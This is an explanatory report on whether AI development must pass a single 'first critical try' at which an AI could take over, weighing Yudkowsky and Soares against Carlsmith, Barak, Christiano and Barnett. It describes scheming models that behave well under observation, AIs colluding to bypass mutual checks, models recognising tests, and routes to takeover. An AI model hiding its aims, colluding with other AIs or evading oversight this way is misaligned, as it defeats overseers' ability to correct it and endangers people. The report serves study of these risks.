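# Whether AI development must pass through a point where AI could kill everyone, and whether control can keep options open

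## The question and the terms it is argued in

Several companies are trying to build AI systems that match and then exceed human ability at most mental work. Some researchers believe that continuing this effort must lead to a point after which an AI could kill or disempower everyone if it tried, and that people will get only one attempt at making such an AI safe. Others doubt that the point exists, think people will have had many attempts before reaching it, or hope to put it off. The best-known case for the first position is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) gives their thesis as the claim that the default outcome of building superhuman AI is that humans lose control of it.

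Specialists' views have diverged over the years. For most of the 2010s, many people in AI thought they might have to solve alignment on the first try or face extinction, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. Some now think the work is mostly done. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he expects current methods to be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress. Transformer considers this optimism premature.

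The answer matters because people's survival depends on what an AI chooses if it would win a conflict with humanity. If it would lose even with its best effort, people survive whatever it wants, so long as they have judged its abilities correctly. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares the AI's position with that of an employee who could try to steal from her company by hacking into its payment system. The money may tempt her, but her scruples, the chance and consequences of failing, or contentment with her job may keep her honest. An AI that could take over easily and by many different routes has fewer reasons to hold back, because it need not fear failure and can probably find another route if it objects to one. Even a mild preference for being in charge might then be enough to make it try. Carlsmith argues that without assuming such an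 easy takeover, it is much harder to infer "this AI will try to seize power" from "power would be useful to this AI", and one has to look at the AI's actual options and motives.

### Terms

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, describes it as the transition from artificial general intelligence, a system about as versatile as a person, to superintelligence, and asks whether it will be hard (abrupt) or soft (gradual). *The Problem*, an essay that expects a quick takeoff, recalls that Go programs took about a year to go from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. But Go is a single skill, and different skills may pass the human level years apart. "Slow" is also relative. Yudkowsky and Christiano debated *Takeoff Speeds*, a 2018 essay by the alignment researcher Paul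 Christiano, and one of the headings in dispute was "Slower takeoff means faster progress". The idea is that in a slow takeoff, weaker AIs have already begun to speed up the world before the strongest ones arrive.

*Alignment* means giving an AI motives that do not lead it to choose catastrophic harm. An AI that runs a national power grid and could hold the country to ransom, but has no wish to, is aligned in this sense even if it schedules maintenance badly. Many writers use the word more broadly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, defines it as the problem of building machines that faithfully try to do what people want, or ought to want. This debate concerns the narrow sense, and the pessimists' standard for meeting it is not high. In a list of "lethalities" that MIRI published, Yudkowsky writes, "If there are any survivors, you solved alignment," and says he would accept a powerful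 AI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people.

*AI control* refers to measures meant to stop an AI from causing a catastrophe even if it tries to. Similarly, a bank may require two signatures on every large transfer whether or not it trusts its clerks. Carlsmith cites the research programme of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, as work that aims at safety even if the AI's motives are as bad as they could be. He also thinks writers on AI concentrate too much on the extremes of perfect motives or perfect containment. Human societies rely on some of each, making crime difficult and teaching children that it is wrong.

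*Scheming* means behaving well while watched in order to gain power later, as a dishonest new hire might keep every rule until the company hands over the keys to the safe. Yudkowsky's list for MIRI describes an AI system that changes its outward behaviour to look more aligned and deceive its programmers. Scheming is especially important in this debate because it makes test results unreliable. When a model makes ordinary mistakes in a test, its developers learn what to fix, but a scheming model that passes the same test misleads them about how it will behave later.

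A *decisive strategic advantage* is the ability to kill or disempower all humans if one tries. This report calls it *takeover ability*. The phrase comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 definition, as Carlsmith quotes it, refers to advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". No human has this ability alone, since even a dictator needs soldiers and officials who obey. Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* describes a range of ways an AI might gain it. At one end, an AI escapes and takes over even though its makers kept it in a secure laboratory and used it only for safety tests. At the other, people have already given AIs most of their power by handing them companies, courts, governments and armies, and the AIs then stop taking instructions.

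Carlsmith points out that "takeover" can mislead because it suggests one coordinated effort. Many AIs with different aims could each escape human control and together hold all the power, even while competing with one another. "Disempower" can also refer to outcomes of different severity. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne distinguish extinction, near-extinction, a loss of autonomy in which humans can no longer make meaningful choices, and a milder loss of control in which AIs rule politically but leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. They count the first three as failures to survive, but not the last. They note that readers can define doom more strictly, which would make it less probable.

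### Three meanings of "a single point"

Much of the disagreement over whether there is a single point comes from confusing three claims. The first is that some AI will be able to take over by itself. The second is that the ability to take over will arrive at one moment. The third is that people get only one attempt at making such AIs safe, because a failure would leave nobody able to correct it.

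Humanity could have only one attempt at making AI safe even if no single AI could defeat it. In an economy where thousands of AIs from rival companies ran the ports, hospitals and armed forces, any one that attacked humanity would fail because the others would help to stop it. But if all of them turned on humans at once, humans would lose and would not get a second attempt. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment, accepts something close to this in the discussion under his essay *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*. He says that once AIs are deep in the infrastructure, it could well amount to an extinction-level event if they suddenly and simultaneously acted with malice.

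Humanity could have only one attempt even if no single moment marks the point of no return. Someone who walks out over thinning ice crosses no visible line, but still cannot apply the lesson of falling through. Barak and the book's defenders disagree here partly because they define the gap differently. Barak argues that capabilities have grown continuously, that AIs will pass human level in different skills at different times, and that people will therefore have more than one chance. A reply beneath his essay places the gap between failures that people can observe and learn from and a failure that "kills the observer". On this account, lessons learned before such a failure is possible must still hold once it is, even if the change is gradual. *Contra Collier on IABIED* makes a similar point about speed. It says the book's scenario deliberately uses AIs that cannot improve themselves much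 until after humanity has lost, to show that the core argument does not need an intelligence explosion.

There could equally be one AI that can win without a clean moment at which it became able to. "Can" hides a probability. One generation of AI might have a 5% chance of success if it tried, the next 20%, the one after that 60%, and nothing marks out any of these as the point. The "one attempt" claim weakens in such a case, because an AI with a one-in-five chance might try and fail, leaving people alive and much better informed. (Whether an AI with poor odds would try is another matter, and a good deal of the later argument depends on it.)

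Finally, a sharp moment can come without a single winner. A war or natural disaster could, within days, push a society that relies on many AIs past the point where it could recover from their failure, even if none of those AIs had become more capable.

Showing that progress is gradual therefore answers the claim about timing, but the claim about learning needs a separate answer. Barak offers one. He expects the tendency to act covertly to change gradually between generations of AI, and so to become visible well before the stakes are final. This is a prediction about evidence, and it could be right or wrong at any speed of progress.

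### What "first critical try" does and does not claim

Yudkowsky calls the moment of danger the *first critical try*. This report uses the phrase to mean the first time humanity depends on an AI choosing not to take over, because the AI would succeed if it tried. This is different from the arrival of the first AI with general abilities, since such systems already exist and have not taken over the world. Carlsmith has examined what the phrase does and does not imply, and most of his points suggest that it settles less of the argument than it seems to.

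An act that relies on an assumption is a critical try with respect to that assumption if it would be disastrous for the assumption to be false. In Carlsmith's example, someone who buys a bottle of water and takes a sip relies on the water not containing a deadly poison, and could not learn from being wrong. Nobody worries about this because the assumption is extremely likely to be true. Having only one try is alarming only when there is a reasonable chance of failure.

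Also, if one never wants something to happen, one must avoid it every time, not just the first. An existential risk is the extreme case, since by definition nobody can learn from the final failure. Carlsmith imagines scientists planning a small experiment near a supervolcano. Based on existing evidence, the experiment is very unlikely to set off an eruption. If the scientists are wrong, they will have no chance to correct the mistake, but that alone is no reason to cancel the experiment.

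The rule applies only to the final failure. People can learn from smaller failures, from research, and from catching an AI in a failed attempt. They also sometimes get complicated things right the first time. Carlsmith's example is the moon landing, where the engineers worked in settings that were less dangerous than the real one but similar enough to make them suitably confident before they tried it. A critical try also does not always require great skill. For instance, if ordinary training turns out not to produce scheming, the first AI capable of takeover may be safe however its makers proceed, although they would have been reckless to count on it.

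The remaining worry is narrower but more serious: lower-stakes practice with AI cannot teach people enough. *Giving AIs safe motivations*, another of Carlsmith's essays, identifies the central difficulty as the lack of any test that is both safe and direct. Testing directly whether an AI would turn down a real chance to take over requires giving it one. In safer tests, a scheming AI might behave well so that people trust it later. The engineers of the moon landing faced many unknowns, but gravity could not deceive them in this way. In his original passage, Yudkowsky grants that people can gather "all sorts of information beforehand" from weaker systems, but he denies that it will be enough.

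Relying on what an AI *cannot* do is also a critical try, in the broad sense of the water bottle example. If a company runs a dangerous AI because it wrongly believes its safeguards will hold, it will be no safer for having relied on the AI's inability rather than its motives. In his later essay, Carlsmith accordingly widens the idea of a critical try to any situation in which humanity's continued power depends on some combination of AIs not choosing to seize it and people succeeding in restricting their options. Nor does passing the test once end the matter. The next AI may be stronger and its makers less careful, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that an aligned AI may not stay aligned, particularly if it has to compete with powerful misaligned ones.

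### Five views

Cappelen and colleagues list four ways in which humanity could survive: science stalls before AI becomes powerful enough to destroy it, humanity bans the research, the AIs' goals keep them from destroying humanity, or people reliably detect and disable any AIs that would. Hardly anyone in this dispute counts on science stalling, and the main positions differ over how far to trust the other three.

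Yudkowsky and Soares argue that continued development will lead to an AI with takeover ability, that safety methods will get their first real test only then, with no second attempt, and that present methods would fail it. Barak and others who expect gradual progress reply that failures will start early and grow in size, so people will get many attempts and many *warning shots*, which are visible, survivable failures that could lead them to change course. Carlsmith thinks people should try to keep power spread widely enough, and defences strong enough, that no single AI ever gains takeover ability, though he is less hopeful about preventing groups of AIs from having it. Advocates of AI control want to get useful work out of AIs they do not trust, and to delay the *trust handoff* until there are good grounds for it. After that step, AIs could defeat humans if they chose to, and humans rely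 on them not to. Those who favour *capability restraint*, which means deliberately slowing, limiting or stopping the growth of AI capability, doubt that any of this can be ready in time without it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) urges the world to prepare for a long pause because nobody knows how hard alignment is.

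## The view that there is one point and one attempt

Yudkowsky set out this argument in "AGI Ruin" (2022), a list of lethalities that MIRI published. In its third point, he writes that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try at running an AI at a "dangerous" level of intelligence. He defines that level as one at which an unaligned AI kills everybody on Earth and nobody gets to try again.

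### A dangerous level of intelligence

Yudkowsky gives five examples. The first AI can build a nanosystem (machinery on the scale of molecules) and has its makers' permission. The second has no permission, but it could get onto the internet and pay somebody to put the ingredients together. The third could get onto the internet and build something smarter than itself on computers it hacks. The fourth understands people well enough to manipulate them like machines, and can communicate with them in both directions. The fifth could improve itself until it could do what the second or fourth can.

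People knowingly hand over something dangerous only in the first example. The level therefore depends on both how clever an AI is and what it can reach, and Yudkowsky writes it as the product "intelligence*capability". He doubts that limiting an AI's reach would add much safety, because he thinks a system much smarter than people could probably escape their control just by producing output for them to look at. This is a conjecture about AIs that nobody has built, and people who put more faith in restricting access would not accept it.

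Yudkowsky does not claim that alignment is impossible. He thinks that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months, but they lack the century of failed attempts that would go into writing it. He compares this to the history of neural networks. For decades most researchers used the sigmoid, a complicated function that passes signals badly through many layers. A far simpler function, which outputs the larger of zero and its input, works much better, but researchers took decades to find it and prove its worth. He expects people to build their first dangerous AI with methods like the sigmoid, before they have found the simpler ones that work better.

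Yudkowsky agrees that weak AIs can be safe, but he says that building only those would not stop another company from destroying the world six months later. In his 2022 account, the way out was a "pivotal use" of AI, a single act large enough to prevent everyone else from building an unaligned one. His stock example is burning all the GPUs, the chips on which AI runs. He does not recommend this, and he says it mildly overestimates the power needed to stop everyone else. An AI that could do it could also kill everyone. A somewhat smaller act might be enough, but he believes that any sufficient act would require an AI powerful enough to be dangerous. Its makers would be like people running a nuclear core, which stays safe only while they actively maintain the properties that keep it from melting down.

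This part of the argument depends on guesses about rivals as well as about AI. Yudkowsky supposes that two years after the first group gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it. He also gives little attention to the possibility that many modest uses of weaker AIs could together make the world safer, which advocates of control take seriously. He conceded in 2022 that a complete stop to progress in both hardware and software would remove the time limit, and his 2025 book with Soares calls for an international halt.

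They also don't expect progress to stall short of the dangerous level. "AGI Ruin" opens its list with AlphaZero, a program that surpassed everything humans had learned about Go after about a day of playing against itself. *The Problem* adds protein structure prediction, where AIs also spent little or no time at the level of the best human professionals. These examples are good evidence that AI can exceed human ability. They are weaker evidence that an AI with general abilities would pass through the human range as fast, because both tasks are narrow and have clear measures of success.

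### Before and After

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares recast the argument as a gap between two periods, which they call Before and After. The chapter concerned has the title "A Cursed Problem", and If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Resources for Chapter 10* describes the problem as getting useful work out of a superintelligence reliably and without a catastrophe. The authors explain the gap most fully in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a page on the book's website. Before, no AI is powerful enough to kill everyone. After, one superintelligence or a set of them could do so if they preferred to. Their reasoning can go into five steps:

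1. Developers work out and test their alignment methods on AIs that could not win a conflict with humanity.
2. The methods must also work on AIs that could win.
3. These AIs differ in the options they really have. An AI that could not win, and understands its position, sees no realistic way to kill everyone. An AI that could win sees one.
4. No safe test reproduces this difference, because an AI with a real chance to take over is already dangerous.
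5. Success therefore rests on a theory of how AIs will behave once the option is real, and nobody can test that theory beforehand in the conditions that matter.

Anyone who grants that AIs will one day be able to take over can hardly dispute the first three steps. Carlsmith also treats the fourth as the central difficulty. Yudkowsky and Soares argue most carefully for the fifth, because there is an obvious reply that researchers could look inside the AI. With a good enough theory of cognition, they might read an AI's internal states, predict which state it would enter if it believed it could take over, and build a simulation that produces a very similar one. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this is possible in principle. But researchers would be relying on the theory to judge whether the state in the laboratory resembles the real one, so the experiment could not confirm the theory. They add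 that an AI's mind is likely to change a lot as it becomes superintelligent, and that if it designs smarter successors, their internals will probably differ from those that people studied. Researchers would then need a theory of how such minds change, which would also be untested.

An untested theory may still be right. To get from "untested" to "likely to fail", Yudkowsky and Soares need a further premise, which is that people understand AI too poorly to make a prediction of this kind. "AGI Ruin" gives some reasons for believing it. A more intelligent system has new options in the world and probably new ways of thinking, so problems may show up that were absent at lower levels, or come back after a first patch had suppressed them. Yudkowsky takes one such problem, an AI that deliberately looks more aligned than it is, and supposes that it falls in the middle of the order in which the problems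 naturally appear. About half of the problems of aligning a superintelligence would then show themselves only after AIs had begun to deceive their makers. (The half follows from the guess about the middle. Nobody has counted the problems.)

Researchers could try to produce the late problems early and study them while AIs are weak. Yudkowsky says this helps to the extent that they forecast all of the problems, manage to produce them in advance, and find solutions in the laboratory that still work outside it, which he thinks "sounds possibly kinda hard". Experiments can partly show how well this works, and evidence from present models is relevant, but his point is that one missed problem could be fatal.

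### What the illustrations are for

Yudkowsky and Soares lean heavily on analogies, and use them to support different parts of the case.

Their example of a co-worker, Bob, illustrates the difference in options. Suppose someone is thinking of making Bob dictator of the country, and first tries him out as mock dictator of a town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople are watching, and can beat him up and deny him the job if he doesn't. As real dictator, he could order the army to intimidate parliament and "oversee" the next election, options he lacked in the town. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how he would use that power. He would not necessarily abuse it, and those who know him may have other grounds for trusting him, because they have met many people and know roughly how power affects them, but nobody has comparable experience of AIs.

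If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies uses space probes to answer a complaint its authors say they often hear, that they are asking for something unscientific. Engineers cannot test a probe in the place where it has to work and have little chance to repair it after launch, yet they sometimes succeed at the first attempt. The book credits this to the engineers' solid understanding of what they were doing, with robust tools and strong predictive theories, and says that AI researchers clearly lack these. Carlsmith uses the moon landing to argue that people can get hard things right the first time. The two sides largely agree about spaceflight but disagree about whether anything in AI can play the role that physics played there.

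The Newtonian delivery is a story meant to show that a theory can do very well in tests and still fail in new conditions. Aliens visit the Earth before anyone has discovered Newtonian mechanics. They promise great wealth if humanity can complete an interstellar delivery, and threaten destruction if it fails. Scientists then discover Newton's laws, which pass every test in a thousand domains, and ask for permission to launch. The delivery would fail, because the laws break down near the speed of light. The only signs of trouble are small anomalies, such as a discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury. A regulator would have to refuse permission on that evidence alone, and on this view a realistic regulator probably could not even tell that refusing was right.

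The story shows that many successful tests can mislead people about conditions far outside the tested range, but not that they usually do. Newton's laws, for example, are good enough for most of the work of sending a probe to Mars, even though the trip is far outside the conditions in which Newton's contemporaries tested them. The delivery failed and the probe succeeds because the delivery's conditions differed more from the tested ones in the respects that matter. We can't tell from either example how large that difference is for AI.

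The book illustrates AI companies' incentives with a ladder that rivals climb in the dark. Each rung multiplies a company's money by five, except the top one, which sets off an explosion that kills everyone. No climber knows which rung is the top, and each safe step makes the next look attractive. A company that stops forgoes the money and is still exposed to the explosion if a rival keeps climbing. The explosion is an assumption of the story, so the ladder supports the book's account of why companies would keep going, not its claim about what would happen if they did. Barak objects that experience with AI so far does not look like such a ladder.

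### Why gradual progress does not close the gap

Yudkowsky responds to the argument that progress will be gradual by saying that "continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize across them". The points are a failure that people survive and one that they do not, and to generalise is to apply what people learned in one set of conditions to another. In a related illustration, a city raises a dragon. Once the dragon is strong enough to defeat the army and burn the city, what its keepers learned when it was small has to hold for the grown animal, whether it took a day or ten years to mature. Raising a hundred dragons that grow at slightly different rates does not remove the difficulty either.

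An AI's behaviour can change suddenly even if its ability grows steadily. Suppose its chance of defeating humanity starts at zero and rises by one percentage point a month, and that it wants power but will try to take it only when the chance reaches 90%. Its ability then grows for seven and a half years before its behaviour changes, and during that time people see only how it acts when it has good reason to behave. This result depends on the AI's patience. If it were willing to try at 10%, or feared that its makers were about to replace it, it would probably try early and lose, and people would learn a great deal. Barak expects failures of this sort long before a failure would be irreversible.

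Yudkowsky also thinks that progress may well be fast, which would make things worse by breaking several assumptions at once. His evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and for tens of thousands of years people's drives served that result well enough, even after they took up farming. Then, within a short time, they acquired a lot of technology, including contraception, and began to reflect more on themselves, and what they wanted no longer matched what selection had favoured. He calls this the one observed case in which an outer optimisation process produced a general intelligence. As critics have told him, one case is thin evidence about a different process. Gradualists can also reject this evidence without affecting his main argument, which does not depend on fast progress.

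Gradual progress can narrow the gap. If each AI is only slightly more capable than the last, the one people studied most recently will be more like the first one able to win than it would be after a jump in ability. Yudkowsky's remark shows that some generalisation is still necessary. How risky that is depends on how much the AIs on either side of the gap differ in practice. He and Soares defend their high estimate of the risk with the reasons already given about untested minds and late problems.

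### AIs that police one another, and AIs that believe they could win

Some people propose building several superintelligences and having them keep watch on each other. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies replies in a footnote that this scheme would also have to work on the first attempt. Developers can test groups of weaker AIs without risking everyone's life, but those tests would again take place Before. The book also says that nobody knows how to make any of the AIs in the group care about people.

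In "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky goes further and expects twenty superintelligences with different goals to cooperate with each other and leave humanity out, because they could reason reliably about one another's code and people could not. In his example, one AI designs a nanosystem and another checks the design. Unknown to their makers, the designer wants to fill the universe with staples and the checker wants paperclips. Without knowing what the checker wants, the designer can commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets its designs through. If the checker can verify the commitment, both gain more from the bargain than from doing their jobs. Yudkowsky notes that human-level intelligences could not do this verification. So even if he is right about superintelligences, mutual policing could still be useful among weaker AIs, though for how long is an open question. His claim that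 very capable AIs could make such bargains is speculative, but the footnote's argument depends only on the weaker claim that nobody could have tested the arrangement under full stakes.

Another proposal is to make a weaker AI believe, wrongly, that it could take over, and train it to hold back. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this trains an AI "dumb enough to be fooled". Being told that one has a weapon is also different from having built it and understanding it in detail. A method that makes the fooled AI hold back has still been tested only on AIs that could not win. This seems right, and the fooled AI cannot be the same as the capable one. But the two may be alike in the ways that determine whether they would attack. If they are, the experiment would still be informative.

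A variant aims to deter a strong AI after its release. Developers would train it in a small simulation, release it into a larger one, and repeat this several times, hoping that it would suspect the real world was another simulation and behave. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, complains that people high up in AI companies suggest this too often. It replies that the real world is far larger and more detailed than any test environment, and is the first that contains a plausible explanation of how the AI came to exist. It also cites METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that GPT-5, a model OpenAI released in 2025, sometimes reasoned about being in a test and changed its approach to suit. This is evidence that a model can suspect a test when it is in one. The claim that an AI could be confident it was *not* in one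 rests on the argument about the world's size and detail. Even if some doubt remained, the piece adds, a superintelligence would have no particular reason to suppose that whoever ran the simulation wanted it to spare humans.

### Later systems have to succeed too

Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* notes that one success would not end the risk, because somebody might then build an even more powerful AI that could also take over. In Yudkowsky's 2022 account, the first aligned AI would prevent this by stopping anyone from building an unaligned one. Unless an AI does this or development halts, people have to succeed with every new generation of AI.

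Small risks then add up. If each of *n* generations has a probability *p* of a fatal failure, and the failures are independent, the chance of surviving them all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 2% risk in each of 30 generations, the chance of survival is about 55%. Halving the risk to 1% raises it to about 74%, and a 90% chance requires a risk of about 0.35% per generation. These numbers are only illustrative, and 2% is far below what Yudkowsky expects on the present path, where he puts the probability of everyone dying at roughly 1. The calculation matters more to people who think alignment will probably succeed, because a risk they would accept for one generation may be too high when repeated over thirty.

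If the risks are independent, people who survive one generation learn nothing about their chances in the next. Independence is a strong assumption, because successive AIs are likely to share training methods and makers. At the opposite extreme, one unknown fact, such as whether a shared training method produces AIs that want power, might decide the outcome for all 30 generations. If there is a 2% chance that this fact is unfavourable, humanity's chance of survival is 98%, however many generations follow.

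Reality may lie somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the shared method is sound and carries no risk, and a 10% chance that it is flawed and carries a 20% risk of disaster in each generation. The risk in the first generation is again 2%, but the chance of surviving all 30 is now about 90%, because disaster can happen only if the method is flawed. Survival is also evidence here that the method is sound. After ten generations without disaster, the probability that it is flawed falls from 10% to about 1%.

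That reassurance holds only if later AIs pose the same risk as earlier ones. If the first ten AIs could not have defeated humanity and the eleventh can, the good behaviour of the first ten is the kind of evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares distrust. The risk per generation may also change. If it starts at 2% and halves each time because people are learning, the chance of surviving 30 generations is about 96%. If it doubles each time because AIs grow stronger faster than people learn to align them, the chance of surviving six generations is about 18%.

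## The view that there will be many attempts

Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, responded to the book in September 2025. He agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that AI will not become safe by itself, but he expects people to build a long series of AIs, each somewhat more capable than the last, and to give them more and more important jobs. If alignment is failing, he thinks people will find out through accidents and misconduct that grow in size, well before any failure could kill everyone.

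Barak applies this to the story of Bob, the co-worker being tested as mock dictator of a town. He says there would be many Bobs, with real jobs. The Bobs of 2025 did short coding tasks. Later ones would work as interns, then as junior staff, then as managers of other Bobs, and perhaps one would become the actual mayor of a town or ruler of a country. For disaster to come without warning, all of them would have to seem perfectly helpful until the day they ran the world, hiding their intentions every time while still failing at some of their other tasks. Barak thinks this is logically possible but very unlikely.

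A critic commenting on Barak's essay said Barak hoped that problems such as users tricking a model into breaking its rules would teach people how to handle an attempted takeover, which the critic saw as a separate problem. Barak replied that people will face a series of similar problems and will only ever have to apply what they learned from the earlier ones to the next. In hacking, for instance, an AI might match a top human expert of 2025, later a top team, and later the best national agency. Defenders could learn at each stage, with AI to help them.

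### Takeover, successors and self-improvement

Barak has three objections to dividing history into a Before and an After. One is that nobody has defined "takeover" well. An AI that took over the United States would probably count. One that took over North Korea might too, since a hostile entity already runs that country and most other countries will not risk a nuclear war to change this. Perhaps even an AI that took over a company and slowly expanded it would count. Another objection is that people will hand over critical systems gradually. A clever AI could partly make up for not being in charge, for example by hacking into a power grid it does not run, but Barak expects it to face many obstacles.

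The most useful part of this objection is that an AI could try to seize something smaller than the world. If it seized a company, nearly everyone would survive and could respond.

Barak also objects to treating AI as a single agent that waits for its successors. For people to get no warning, a model would have to develop covert aims, be satisfied with nothing short of taking over the world, identify with later models, and leave the takeover attempt to one of them. But an AI already running a fairly large company could pursue its own goals there, and Barak sees no reason why it would keep hiding them so that a later model could take over.

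There would also be many copies of each model, and several companies with models of similar ability. Barak says that even if every copy judged correctly that an escape was worth the risk, people might detect some of them. If 1,000 copies each tried, with an independent 1% chance of detection, people should catch about ten, and the probability of catching none would be less than one in 20,000. However, copies of one model are likely to reason alike, so if one decides to wait, the rest may well do the same, leaving no attempts to detect. Another of Barak's critics asked him to suppose that all scheming AIs were perfect allies, each indifferent to whether it or another took over. They would then lose little by waiting. Barak agrees that collusion is among the harder things to study, but he thinks researchers can measure it and track it over time.

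His remaining objection concerns recursive self-improvement, in which a model trains its successor without human help and the successor trains the next. Barak considers this the only potentially true story of a sudden break, but he thinks it would take time. Suppose one model takes 8 months to train, the next 4, the next 2, and so on. The total is

8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + … = 8 / (1 − ½) = 16 months.

Any number of generations would fit into those 16 months, so the process does run away, but over months rather than seconds. The total depends heavily on the assumption that each model takes half as long as the one before. If each took 90% as long, the total would be 80 months, and if each took just as long, the total would grow without limit.

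Barak doubted in 2025 that AI was heading this way. Developers turn electricity into computation and computation into intelligence. Large gains at the first stage need new chips and data centres, which take time to build. At the second stage, he says, even the best ideas, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, have mostly helped researchers use more of the hardware they already had. He expects AI's help with research to keep progress on its present course, which he thinks would otherwise be hard to sustain.

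In the example of 8, 4 and 2 months, the first four models are ready after 15 months, and all the others arrive during the 16th month. Researchers who needed a month to study each model before its successor appeared could keep up with only the first three. Many generations therefore provide many chances to learn only if AI speeds up the study of each model as much as it speeds up the building of the next.

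### Many chances, all wasted

Barak does not think that many chances ensure success. He writes that humanity "is still perfectly capable of blowing all its shots." People might explain failures away, or see that safety was getting worse and fail to act together. Harm could then grow exponentially, as AI's capabilities have. He hopes that researchers will have strong ways to measure, monitor and predict the risks by the time AIs are integrated deeply enough to cause extinction by turning malicious together.

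One of Barak's co-authors on a paper about scheming disagrees with him about what failure would look like. As models get better at recognising tests, and developers train them against the misbehaviour they see, the observed rate of misbehaviour may fall to zero, which would look like progress even though the underlying problem remained. Barak himself considers it risky for AIs to be used only inside one company with no competitors. This exception is important because his argument relies on what people learn from AIs in ordinary use.

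### A last try

Matthew Barnett thinks the phrase "first try" is a mistake. He argued this in a June 2024 comment on *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Tom Barnes's guide for philanthropists. If the phrase refers to the first AI with general abilities, he says, the claim is probably false, because AIs are already fairly general and are far too weak to disempower anyone. If it means that people cannot reverse the wide use of AI, the same is true of electricity and the internet. If it means the last system people build before they lose power, "last try" would be a better name. Barnett adds that other AIs would probably have done much of the work on that system, so it is unclear how much the try would be humanity's.

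Barnett's term "last" is a useful correction to "first" because it suggests that the builders have long experience, not that they are beginners. But it fits only if the attempt fails. If the AI could take over and does not, people survive and build another, so the attempt was the first of its kind. Both terms can refer to the same system, and choosing between them does not tell us whether its builders learned what they needed to know from earlier systems.

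Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that people will probably have many attempts at making AI safe. The three co-founded Mechanize, an AI company, and say critics tell them their work will destroy the world. They point out that people made cars, planes and electricity safer by using them, finding faults and fixing them, and they ask why AI should be different. They mainly compare AI development to genetically engineering people to be more intelligent. After many generations, the enhanced people could easily defeat everyone else, but there would have been many earlier stages at which people could notice problems and adjust. The three also give Microsoft as an example of something in between, since nobody can simply switch it off but it cannot easily take over the world. They expect AIs to pass through a similar middle range, able to resist control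 in some circumstances but not in others.

Barnett and colleagues' evidence from AI itself is that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. OpenAI achieved this by releasing models, seeing what went wrong and patching it, without having solved alignment. This is evidence that patching works on faults that developers can see and survive. But all of it comes from models that could not have taken over, so Yudkowsky and Soares can accept it without changing their minds. Barnett and colleagues object that a theory is unfalsifiable if it makes predictions only about future superintelligence and none about earlier systems. The comparison with engineered humans also understates the difficulty with AI, because a human generation takes decades and people have long experience of one another's motives.

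Other reviewers doubt that there will be a clean break. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, finds no clear reason in the book to expect a break between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first that could end human control. He guesses that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind something like the jump from chimpanzee to human intelligence. Clara Collier argues in a comment under *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the book's scenario makes sense only if there is a radical discontinuity between the first AI with general abilities and earlier systems. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that they need one. Kraus's point still matters for how likely alignment methods are to fail once AIs could end human control. If there is no jump, he says, improving alignment step by step could continue to be useful.

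### What people can learn before the critical try

Paul Christiano drew the main distinction in this dispute three years before the book appeared. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a response to "AGI Ruin", he agrees that alignment has to succeed on the first critical try, but rejects the claim that people can learn nothing about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. He says that Yudkowsky often conflates the two claims. The difference is large because researchers normally solve scientific problems with experiments, and solving them without experiments is incredibly hard. Alignment researchers already have small-scale models of alignment failures, open theoretical questions, and standards for understanding an AI's internals that they cannot yet meet.

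Christiano finds alignment unusual because nothing forces developers to solve it. An aircraft maker cannot sell planes that crash, but an AI company can probably sell valuable products without having solved alignment. He concludes that this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not so much harder for science.

The charge is not quite fair to Yudkowsky's original passage, where he denies only that such learning will be enough. It applies better to arguments that everything learned from weaker AIs is nearly worthless. Once both sides agree that people can learn something from weaker AIs, their disagreement is about how much.

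Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot. Yudkowsky worries about problems that appear only after AIs have begun to deceive their makers. Christiano replies that researchers can study deception in advance and, if they solve it, go on to study the later problems. If they fail, he says, everyone dies and the later problems make no difference. This seems right, provided that there is still time to study the later problems once deception is solved.

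He also doubts that an AI could hide its abilities until it was ready to attack. Developers constantly train AIs to do impressive things, and training selects against any that hold back. So before an AI can develop molecular nanotechnology, people will have seen one do something slightly less impressive. But this argument is about abilities, and an AI could do its best at every task and still hide what it wanted. Christiano also points out that developers keep training AIs as their intelligence increases, so alignment methods need not make one large jump from weak AIs to strong ones. By the time AIs can double the pace of AI research, he thinks they could greatly speed up alignment research too.

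Despite his optimism, he thinks there is a good chance that an AI catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup, with little opportunity to resist. Once AI has large effects on the world, the world could become unrecognisable within years, and possibly months. He also says that no current alignment plan is particularly likely to work without a lot of revision.

### How much is enough

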